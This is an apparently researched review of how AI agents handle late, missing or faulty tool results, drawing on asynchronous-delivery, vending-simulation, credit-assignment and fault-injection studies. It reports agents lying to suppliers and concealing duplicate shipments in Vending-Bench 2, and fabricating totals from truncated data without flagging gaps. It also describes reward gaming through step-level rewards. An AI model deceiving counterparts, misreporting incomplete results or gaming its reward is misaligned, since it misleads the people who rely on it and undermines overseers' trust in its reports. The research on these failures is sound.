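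Average overall task success was 26.0% with asynchronous delivery and 29.7% with batched delivery, which holds the results until every subagent has finished and then delivers them together. Each agent attempted every task three times in each mode, and all nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 points. If the mode made no difference, nine independent comparisons would all favour the same mode only about once in 256 times. The agents share the same tasks, so the comparisons aren't fully independent, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Eight of the nine agents also used more tokens with asynchronous delivery, and GPT-5.6 Terra's main agent used twice as many.

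Two traces suggest how the asynchronous runs went wrong. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while another subagent still held a set of plans that the answer required. Ending the run cancelled that subagent, so the plans never arrived. In a task to recover database records from an encrypted log, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 each opened the database before any subagent had reported, then filled in records from assumptions, leaving one value at 100 when it should have been 150. In the batched mode, both models found the encryption key first and decoded the log. The agents in the asynchronous runs acted before they examined the evidence, and missing information alone can't explain their failures because the subagents' reports didn't contain the full answer in either mode.

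As a remedy, the researchers instructed three agents to rebuild their whole remaining plan whenever a result arrived. Response scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the runs needed 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers didn't report whether the agents had rebuilt their plans, so the gains may have been small because the agents ignored the instruction or because their new plans were no better.

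### Timeouts and duplicate writes

Most results in these benchmarks arrive late rather than never. When a call times out, however, the harness stops waiting and tells the agent only that no reply came in time. If an agent tries to pay a supplier's invoice and the call times out, it sees the same message whether the payment service never received the request, tried to pay and failed, paid but had its reply lost, or is still processing the payment.

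Suppose that in 30 of every 100 timeouts the payment went through. An agent that always retries will make 30 double payments, while one that never retries will leave 70 invoices unpaid. Checking whether the payment exists before retrying would work better, though it takes one extra call. Even this isn't completely safe, because the first request may still be in a queue. A check at 10:01 could correctly find no payment, and the service could then make the payment at 10:02.

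An idempotent operation avoids the problem, because repeating it does no harm. Some operations are idempotent by nature, such as setting an account's credit limit to €500, though adding €500 to the limit is not. The harness can make a payment idempotent by attaching a unique key to the request, provided the service records which keys it has handled. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the earlier outcome instead of paying a second time. This only works if the retry carries the same key. A language model may invent a new key for each attempt, or lose the old one when the harness compacts its history, so it's safer for the harness to create and store the keys.

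Duplication can also occur when an agent makes one request and receives the result twice. *Async-RBench* covers this case, and no agent scored above 18.5 on it. The low scores don't show how often agents wrote something twice, because they include the zeros for ending early. In the one replay the paper describes in detail, the agent twice recorded that it had accepted the same result, but the excerpt doesn't show it repeating any work.

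*AsyncTool* would miss many repeated calls because its check on the sequence of calls accepts any run that includes the correct ones. An extra call is penalised only if it changes the final state. To estimate how often agents repeat a completed action, such as a payment, an experiment would need to make a write time out after it had succeeded and then count the blind retries. None of these experiments did so.

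### Knowing how long to wait

Time in *Robotouille* and *AsyncTool* advances only when the agent acts, so a two-turn delay stays two turns however long the model takes. Delays in real services depend on clock time, which the agent loop does not show the model. Unless someone adds a timestamp, the model cannot tell whether two seconds or two hours passed between two tool results.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in environments that keep changing regardless of what the agent does, and sets time limits on some tasks. It also checks the agent's write actions (those that change something), so it could in principle penalise a duplicate payment even when the final answer looks right. Because the benchmark covers ambiguity, noise and cooperation between agents as well, an overall score wouldn't show how well a model handles time.

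*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents wait for events. It has 100 tasks set in ten imitation websites, where scripted events unfold over ten minutes. A typical task is to watch a share price and notify the user when it reaches $500. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end. Without these tasks, an agent could score well by guessing that the event had happened.

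The researchers compared two waiting tools. The first, *sleep*, pauses the agent for as many seconds as the agent chooses. The second, *wait_for*, takes a description of an event and a maximum waiting time. It checks the web page about once a second and compares the text with the text at the start. When something new appears, it asks a language model whether the change matches the description, and returns control to the agent if it does. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting, including those from a second experiment that stretched the tasks to 40 minutes.

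| Task length and tool | Tasks completed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, *sleep* | 68 of 100 | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| 10 minutes, *wait_for* | 75 of 100 | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
| 40 minutes, *sleep* | 56 of 100 | $4.65 | 38.9 s |
| 40 minutes, *wait_for* | 69 of 100 | $0.48 | 54.8 s |

The cost difference is large because the agents used *sleep* badly, pausing for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, before checking again. Each check requires another call to the model, with another screenshot to read. With *wait_for*, ordinary software does most of the checking. Agents using it reacted about 10 to 16 seconds later, which hardly matters for most tasks but might for a share purchase.

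GPT-5.4 also gave up too soon. With *sleep*, it wrongly ended 6 of the 20 tasks in which nothing happens, compared with 1 when it used *wait_for*. In some of these runs, it recognised that the event hadn't occurred but stopped instead of continuing to wait. In one closing message, it said it had checked the chats and had not found the mention it was looking for. Most failures with *sleep* in the 40-minute experiment also came from stopping too early.

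Maldaner and colleagues changed the tool and kept the model and tasks the same, so the comparison is reasonably good. However, the gap of seven tasks in the shorter runs could still be chance, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, completed about as many tasks with either tool. GPT-5.4 did worse with *wait_for* on tasks where the agent has to keep acting to find new information, for example by opening each conversation to look for an attachment. It completed 50% of these tasks with *wait_for* and 60% with *sleep*, presumably because *wait_for* monitors one page and is less useful when the new information is on another.

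The experiment doesn't establish whether GPT-5.4 tracked the elapsed time correctly. It may have done so and still not waited long enough. To find out, researchers could ask the model during a run how much time has passed, or compare runs with and without a visible clock. The question matters less in practice with *wait_for*, because the software tracks the time.

### Ways to return a late result

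Designers have several ways to make late results easier to handle, and the benchmarks test some of them much better than others.

The simplest remedy is for the tool's first reply to state that the work hasn't finished, because a reply such as "accepted" or "OK" can lead the agent to move on. *AsyncTool* already does this with its placeholder, but weaker models still continued without waiting and invented the missing values. Clear wording is evidently not enough for these models. It may still help, but the benchmark has no version with a vaguer message to test this. Adding one example of a successful run to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.26% to 6.74% and the larger Qwen2.5-72B's from 31.04% to 34.55%.

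A job identifier lets the agent match a late result to the request that produced it. This matters most when several calls are pending and their results may arrive out of order. *AsyncTool* labels every late result with its task and original call, so its scores include whatever benefit the labels bring. Agents still confused tasks, and without a run that omits the labels, we can't tell how much the labels reduced that confusion.

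Tool results should carry the time or version of the data they describe, so that agents can recognise stale results. In one *Async-RBench* task, a subagent reported that a security patch had passed its tests. The report arrived after another subagent had rewritten the project's history, and the tests had run on the old version. A timestamp for the report's arrival would have made it look current, but its version identifier showed which version the subagent had tested. In another task, the agent correctly used version 2 of a configuration profile even though a later message still cited version 1.

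Status queries let an agent check on a job when it needs to. The *SentinelBench* results suggest that agents shouldn't decide how often to check, at least when *sleep* is their only way to wait. The Model Context Protocol's suggested polling interval partly addresses this, and a harness can go further by doing the polling itself and waking the model only when the status changes. The saving grows with the length of the job. Using *wait_for* cut the median cost to a fifth in the ten-minute tasks and to about a tenth in the 40-minute ones.

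Batched delivery is the simplest option for subagents, and in *Async-RBench* it improved the success rate of all nine agents. It also gives the main agent less opportunity to finish before the results arrive. But the main agent has to wait for the slowest subagent, and it gets no early results that could show it is on the wrong track. A gain of 3.7 points may justify the wait when the task isn't urgent. A designer could also batch only the results that the next decision depends on, although the benchmark didn't test this.

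Finally, the harness can reject an action that comes too early. In one *Async-RBench* run, the main agent put off using a subagent's result, then tried to import its file. The tool rejected the import, and the agent later corrected the mistake. The same benchmark lets an agent end its run with results still outstanding. A harness could instead reject the first attempt to finish and list the pending jobs. The agent would need a way to override this rejection, since some jobs never return.

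## Simulations and training experiments with outcomes many steps away

Unlike most late tool results, sales figures and final scores carry no label linking them to the actions that produced them. If an agent lowers a price on Friday and sells more on Saturday, the figures alone don't show whether the lower price caused the increase. Researchers study this problem in simulated businesses, where an agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions before the final balance is known. It also arises in training, where a developer may have only one score to judge forty tool calls.

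### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers through a search engine and orders from them by email, and the goods reach its storeroom a few days later. A subagent moves stock into the machine, collects the cash and sets prices. Each tool call advances the clock by 5 minutes to 5 hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

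Every morning the agent learns what it sold the day before. The simulation calculates sales from the price, adjusts them for the weekday, month, weather and choice of products, and adds random noise, so it is hard to learn the effect of a price change. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded average sales of 6 to 7 cans of Red Bull a day, with weekend peaks of 8 to 10. If it had cut the price on a Friday and sold nine cans on Saturday, it could easily have credited the price cut with a rise that happens every weekend. It would have needed sales records from earlier Saturdays to separate the two effects. Sonnet discovered the weekend effect, which the one human who played the game missed.

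Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The comparison between the human and the models is rough because the human played for five hours and reached day 67, while the models often ran for longer. The averages also don't show how much the runs differed. Gemini 1.5 Flash finished with slightly more money than it started with on average, but one good run raised the mean, and the other four failed within days without selling anything. Sonnet had by far the best average, but it lost money in two of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one.

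### Restocking before the delivery

The failed runs often began the same way. After placing an order, the agent received a confirmation email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods were there and told the subagent to restock the machine. If the delivery had not yet come, the subagent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for some other explanation.

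Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent concluded that the system had failed and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. The worst o3-mini run started with the same mistake about a delivery. The model later began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't run, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended.

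Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked its storeroom only once, before the goods arrived, and went on believing that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It sent the supplier legal threats every day, first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. In both cases, the agent treated an old message as a description of the present, and would have avoided the mistake by querying the storeroom again.

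A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, and more than 800 messages later noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It tried to restock again and made some sales. The email had already been in its inbox, but the agent had not connected it to the earlier error.

Rare mistakes can ruin a large share of long runs. Suppose an agent handles 60 deliveries and has a 1% chance of misjudging each one. If every misjudgement ends the business, only 55% of runs survive (0.99⁶⁰). If the agent recovers from nine misjudgements out of ten, 94% survive. A test with one or two deliveries would probably miss the problem and would not measure recovery.

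Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents failed because records of their orders had dropped out of the context, although the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its history had reached this limit, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had almost no correlation with the day the history reached the limit (0.17). Lost records generally can't explain Haiku's early failures, because its whole history still fitted into its context. But these figures are averages, so lost records may still have contributed to some failures.

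### How orders overshoot in a supply chain

The final balance in *Vending-Bench* depends on pricing, choice of supplier and luck as well as ordering mistakes. The beer game, a classroom exercise, tests only ordering. A retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a brewery, and deliveries take several weeks. Human players often order too much because they lose track of what is already on its way.

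Orders can swing widely even when every buyer keeps track of its stock and outstanding orders. Suppose each buyer wants enough stock, on hand and on order, to cover three weeks at the latest rate of demand. Customers then go from buying 4 crates a week to 8. The retailer orders 8 crates to replace what it sold and another 12 to raise its cover from 12 crates to 24, making 20. The wholesaler sees demand jump from 4 to 20 and applies the same rule, so it orders 20 + 3 × 16 = 68. A week later the retailer is back to ordering 8, and the wholesaler has so much stock coming that it orders nothing. An increase of 4 crates in weekly customer demand has made the wholesaler's orders swing by 68.

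The usual measure of this effect is the variance of a buyer's orders divided by the variance of the demand it faces. A ratio above 1 means the buyer amplifies swings in demand. A controlled test of a language model would use the same customer demand in every run, change only the delivery delay, and compare the model's orders and costs with those of a fixed rule. *Vending-Bench* has neither a version with instant delivery nor a fixed-rule baseline, so it shows that agents mishandled deliveries but not how much money the delay cost them.

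### A year with unreliable suppliers

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, extends the simulation to a full year and makes the feedback less dependable. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can go out of business or try to cheat the agent, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

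The strongest models of 2026 do far better than the early ones. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, while Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. Grok 4.3 had averaged only $35 on the same test, so better tools can't explain all of the progress. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. The collapses of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current systems.

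These averages come from five or six runs per model, so small gaps mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 finished $1,947 behind Claude Opus 5, for example, but the leaderboard lists a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5's average. There also seems to be plenty of room above the top score. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate, not a measured human score, that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance.

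A balance after a year gives little idea of which decisions produced it. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, criticises business simulations in general for this and scores parts of the operation separately, including work at individual sites. It also describes another recent benchmark that attributes gains and losses to particular actions. *MerchantBench* simulates online selling, where feedback arrives after different delays and early decisions limit later ones.

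Simulations are good for studying how errors build up and how much runs differ, because researchers can repeat the same year with the same starting money. They can't show how often such errors happen in real businesses, because the designers choose how late deliveries are and how many suppliers cheat, and leave out whatever they didn't think of. Andon Labs therefore also runs a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent based on Claude $100,000 to run the shop and uses what it learns to improve its benchmarks.

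Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. The agent had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. The simulation couldn't have revealed this because a vending machine has no staff. But one shop isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and without a similar shop run by a human manager for comparison, it's unclear how much of the loss the agent caused. New shops often lose money at first, and the rent alone is $7,500 a month.

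### One score for forty steps

Training an agent on long tasks raises the same difficulty. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the only reward comes at the end of a run and the developer has to decide how much of it to assign to each step.

Suppose an agent attempts the customer export eight times, taking 40 steps each time. Six attempts succeed and score 1, and two fail and score 0. A common training method subtracts the group's average, here 0.75, from each score and applies the difference to every step in the run. Some versions also rescale the difference. One run failed because the agent deleted the old records at step 12 without counting the new ones. All 40 steps in that run receive −0.75, so training makes the 39 sensible calls less likely along with the deletion. A pointless call in a successful run also receives the same +0.25 as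 the call that made the run succeed.

These errors tend to average out over many runs, because sensible calls also gain credit in successful runs, whereas the early deletion occurs mainly in failures. But real tool calls can be slow and expensive, which makes many runs hard to collect. The agent also has to succeed sometimes. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and no step receives any signal.

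Discounting doesn't solve the problem. Many methods multiply the final reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each step between the action and the reward. With a factor of 0.95, the call at step 12 receives 24% as much credit or blame as the call at step 40. This makes sense if later actions matter more, but here it shifts blame from the deletion to whatever the agent did last.

### Judging each step with hindsight

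*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to find the step that mattered. After a run, a second model, the reflector, reads what happened from a given step onwards, including the rewards, and writes advice for that step. The method inserts the advice into the agent's original prompt and measures how the probabilities of its possible actions change. The credit for action a in state s is proportional to

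log(π′(a|s) ÷ π₀(a|s))

apart from a correction that is the same for every action in that state. Here π₀ is the agent's probability for the action before it sees the advice, and π′ is the probability afterwards. The table applies this to step 12 of the failed export, with invented probabilities.

| Possible call at step 12 | Before advice | After advice | Log ratio | After the training update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
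| Delete the old records | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | 0.29 |
| Count the new records | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 | 0.59 |
| Ask for the job's status | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 |

The reflector has nothing to correct at the sensible steps, so the probabilities hardly change there and the ratios stay near zero. The deletion gets almost all the blame. The last column shows the target for an update that moves halfway from the old probabilities to the new ones on a logarithmic scale. Moving only part of the way limits the damage if the advice is wrong.

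In a simple game where the correct credit for each action is known, the method estimated that credit as accurately from about 10 sample runs as simple averaging did from about 1,000. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-4o mini as the reflector, on four sets of BabyAI tasks, in which an agent follows instructions such as picking up a key in a grid of rooms. The trained model was about as successful as a small network trained from scratch with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but needed nearly 50 times fewer steps. It needed about 10 times fewer steps than PPO on a 3-billion-parameter language model.

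Those savings are probably somewhat overstated. The larger PPO baseline used a different model, Qwen2.5 3B, and a second stage of the new method's training used the real rewards directly. The count also leaves out the calls to the reflector for every step of every run. In a more convincing comparison, the agent was trained on the final score of each run, without working out credit for single steps. This approach did well only on the easiest set of tasks, where the untrained agent already succeeded 25% of the time.

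The advice doesn't have to be perfect. In another test, the researchers replaced it with simple statements about whether each action was right, and deliberately made some of them false. Training still worked when 70% of the statements were correct, compared with about half for random statements. Silent failures are a harder problem. If the export scores as a success because its status is "completed", the reflector has no failure to explain, and its output may well describe the deletion as a good step. The method also has to list every possible action at each step, which is easy in a grid with a handful of moves but hard for tool calls, which can contain almost any text.

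### Taking credit from the tool's own replies

A cheaper source of credit is the text that the environment returns anyway. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, search each reply for set phrases. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, "You pick up" counts as progress and scores +1, while "Nothing happens" scores −1. Other replies score 0. A second signal looks at the last few steps and imposes a penalty if all of them failed, or a milder one if none made progress. The method combines the signals into a score C and multiplies the step's usual return R, the discounted reward from that step onwards, by a weight:

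C = α × (reply score) + β × (history score)

new return = R × (1 + λC), with upper and lower limits on the weight

When the researchers varied each parameter in turn, the values that scored best were α = 1.5, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.4. With these values and without the limits, a step with a positive reply gets a weight of 1.6. A step where nothing happens gets 0.4, or 0.08 if the previous few steps also failed. In a successful 40-step run, useful actions therefore receive much more credit than wasted ones.

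With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from 2024, the method completed 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks. HGPO, the step-level method it builds on, completed 92.0%, and GRPO, which uses only the final score, completed 77.9%. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore came with step-level credit, which earlier methods already provided. With the larger Qwen2.5 7B, the new method scored 96.0% and the best earlier method 95.3%, a gap small enough to be chance. The paper also reports a gain of 4 points over HGPO with the 7B model, but its HGPO figures are identical for both model sizes, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

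On WebShop, where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description, Huo and colleagues report that their method got the best score for partial matches but not for complete success. With the smaller model, it succeeded in 75.9% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for GraphGPO, another step-level method. Their tests on ALFWorld also leave some doubt about why the method works. It scored 91.0% without the history signal and 91.4% without the reply signal, both slightly below plain HGPO's 92.0%. Each signal seems to help only when combined with the other, and this finding needs an independent check.

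The formula is also poor at assigning blame in failed runs. If a failure scores 0 and there are no other rewards, the weighted return is 0 at every step, so the deletion at step 12 of the failed export would get no more blame than the other steps. If failures scored −1 instead, the weights would work backwards, penalising a step with a positive reply (−1.6) more than one where nothing happened (−0.4).

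### When the agent learns to please the measure

Rewards for single steps give training more feedback, but the agent can optimise them instead of the task. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for finishing a chore in ALFWorld and 0.1 for each reply of "You open". An agent that opens and closes the same drawer can collect 2 points in 40 steps without doing the chore. Huo and colleagues reduce this risk by multiplying the final return rather than adding to it, so opening drawers gains nothing in a run whose final return is zero. Within a successful run, however, opening an irrelevant drawer still gets the same weight as picking up the object the task requires.

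A common precaution is to reward changes in a measure of progress instead of particular actions. If opening a drawer adds 0.1 to the measure, closing it subtracts 0.1, so repeatedly opening and closing it earns no net reward. But somebody still has to choose the measure, and can choose badly. If progress in the customer export is measured using a list of good phrases, the list might well include "completed", which the service also returns for a partial copy.

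Too much weight on an intermediate signal can also reduce success on the task. When Huo and colleagues doubled the weight on their history signal from 0.8 to 1.6, ALFWorld success fell from 95.3% to 89.9%, lower than with no history signal. They don't show what the agents did differently, so the drop could come from noisier training rather than from agents gaming the signal.

Waiting for the final outcome doesn't remove the risk, because the outcome is also a measure. In *Vending-Bench 2*, which scores agents only on their bank balance, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to conceal duplicate shipments. A discount won by lying adds as much to the balance as an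 honest one, so training agents on that balance would reinforce lying as well as honest negotiation.

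## Fault-injection experiments: failures that are reported and failures that are not

When an agent ends a simulated year with little money, researchers can rarely trace the loss to one misleading tool result. Fault injection makes this easier because they plant the misleading result themselves. In these experiments, agents usually react sensibly when a tool reports an error, but they often base their answers on wrong or incomplete data when the tool returns it without an error.

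In a fault-injection experiment, researchers place a layer of software between the agent and its tools. Most calls pass through unchanged, but at a chosen point the layer returns a timeout, an altered number or half of the requested rows. The researchers then run the same task without the fault and compare the outcomes. One fault-free run isn't enough, because agents don't do the same thing every time. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared pairs of fault-free runs by the same model on the same task, and only 63.3% of the pairs ended in the same state. Without this baseline, a 60% match between runs with and without an injected timeout could be mistaken for serious damage caused by the timeout.

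### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem with silent errors. They generated 300 sums such as 9 × (20 + 7) and showed each model a calculator's answer with a digit changed, digits added or removed, or the sign reversed. The five models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, often copied the wrong answer and made up working to justify it. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the same model's accuracy without a calculator.

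A warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, which was correct half the time. Without a warning, GPT-4 judged 92% of the answers correctly and Command-R 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were better at catching errors in calculations they could do themselves. They also caught more errors when the wrong answer differed from the correct one in more characters, while the numerical size of the error mattered much less.

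These results may not carry over to agents. A model can check a calculator because it can do some arithmetic itself, but an agent usually calls a tool to get information it doesn't have, such as the number of customers in a database. Also, nobody asks the agent during a task whether it accepts the last result.

### Half of the sales figures

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks in a more realistic setting. The agents had eight tools that worked on real files with real access permissions, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks needed between two and seven tool calls and had an alternative route to the answer if a tool failed. The researchers injected nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half of all retries, while the other six were permanent.

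Four models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, made a total of 2,100 runs with injected faults. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one and graded the run as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. The table pools the results for all four models, and its last column, calculated from the others, gives the percentage of failed runs that ended in a fabrication.

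| Fault | What the agent received | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | Part of the data, no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | Corrupted data, no error | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | Refusal by the operating system | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Timeout | Timeout error | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
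| Network error | Service unavailable | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Login required | Refusal by the service | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Script failure | Error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Not found | Missing file or record | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | Database error | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Truncated data caused by far the most fabrication. In one run, the agent received half of the rows in a sales table and reported "total revenue across all rows" of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. It had correctly added up the rows it received, but its answer gave no sign that any were missing.

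The 38.3% probably understates the danger. In 84 of the runs counted under partial success, the fault changed nothing (for example, because the result already had only one row), and in 17 more it never fired. If all the fabrications came from the remaining runs, the rate in those would be about 56%. But the paper reports outcomes only for runs with planted faults, so some of these agents might have given a wrong answer even without the fault.

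The high rate of honest failure on denied permissions is less impressive than it looks. Agents rarely found another way to the data, partly because the researchers had blocked the obvious repair, changing the file's permissions. When the researchers allowed this, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

### Accepting bad data on first contact

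Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents usually fabricate because they accept faulty data the first time they see it, without retrying or commenting, and build an answer on it. They call this silent ingestion, and argue that it is a more common cause than running out of options after many retries.

The retry counts seem to support this. Among the runs with permanent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of cases and admitted failure in 82.2%, while agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%. But part of this gap comes from the counting method, because truncated and corrupted results don't visibly fail, so those runs fall into the low-retry group almost automatically. If they all did, the fabrication rate in the rest of that group would be about 14%. For denied permissions and missing logins, fabrication stayed between 11% and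 15% however often the agent retried.

For the two faults without an error message, the researchers therefore counted how often the agent repeated the affected call. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The fault was permanent, so the tool would have returned bad data however often the agent repeated the call. More repeats could only have helped by prompting the agent to look elsewhere.

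Two further experiments give better evidence. In the first, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the position of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. In the second, they stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action. The rate of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on truncated data. Writing out its reasoning apparently gives an agent a chance to remark that a result looks incomplete.

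Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast between reported and unreported failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool, and the tool always failed. When the tool returned an error status, the model never made up a value or gave a false reason for refusing. When the tool returned an "ok" status with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, the model did one or the other in 45.3% of cases.

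Truncation was the worst fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study, but it caused only 3.5% dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' study. The two studies cut their data in different places. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so the agent had nothing to report. Half a sales table, however, still contains enough numbers to calculate a total. The danger seems to depend less on how much data is missing than on whether the agent can still produce an answer from what is left.

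### Does the fault matter more than the model?

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does. They base this partly on the finding that the fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Both shares are small, and the rest of the variation depends on the task, chance and how particular models react to particular faults. Such percentages tend to be low for yes-or-no outcomes even when the underlying rates differ a lot, but with values this low, neither factor predicts a single run well.

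The comparison also depends almost entirely on truncated data. The fault matters more than the model when truncated data is included, but less when it is excluded. Across the other eight faults, average fabrication rates range only from 6.1% to 16.4%, and the models differ by more than that. The published percentages imply that DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in about 7 of its 444 runs with those faults, or 1.6%, while the other three models averaged about 17%.

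General ability doesn't fully explain how often models fabricate answers. Across all nine faults, the rate of correct answers ranged from 18.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4, while fabrication rates fell from 25.9% to 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, at 62.9%, but fabricated in 19.0% of runs. When Haiku failed, it made up an answer slightly more often than it admitted the failure.

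### Checking the answer against the tool results

As a remedy, Kaynar and colleagues added a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agent. After an error appears, the supervisor reviews each step and can send a correction, for instance if the agent keeps retrying a permanent fault. Before the agent submits its answer, a series of checks runs:

1. For totals, averages and counts, a program repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved.
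2. For other values, a program searches the tool results and objects if none of the main figures in the answer appears there.
3. If the answer contains no figure to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
4. The supervising model checks whether the answer still addresses the original question.

After an objection, the agent revises its answer once, so a mistaken objection doesn't have to ruin a correct run. The researchers moved most of the checking into ordinary code because an earlier version, in which a model judged whether the answer was made up, objected to correct answers almost as often as to wrong ones.

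With the full system, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The supervisor added considerable computation, averaging 6.4 model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The supervisor was stronger than any of the agents, so some of the improvement may come from its advice and not from the checks. A test with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent would have shown whether it's better to add a supervisor or use a stronger agent.

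The system helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of these 324 runs, the supervisor never acted, because it responds only to errors and none appeared. The final checks don't help much either, because a program that repeats the revenue calculation from the rows the agent received will also get $32,000. Catching the mistake would require information from outside those rows, such as a separate count of the rows in the table.

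### Noticing a problem and recovering from it

An agent that fails to recover may have missed the problem, or seen it and been unable to solve it. Kraishan measured the two separately. He used 24 tasks from an established benchmark, such as travel booking and share trading, and planted one fault in each run. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed, or returned a plausible but wrong value. After that, the tools worked normally, apart from any that had disappeared.

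The six models formed three pairs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies, and a standard model from the same family. Together they made 1,920 runs, and the analysis covers the 1,694 in which the planned fault occurred or no fault was planned. Another model, which was not told whether there was a fault, read what the agent wrote after the faulty result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

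| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
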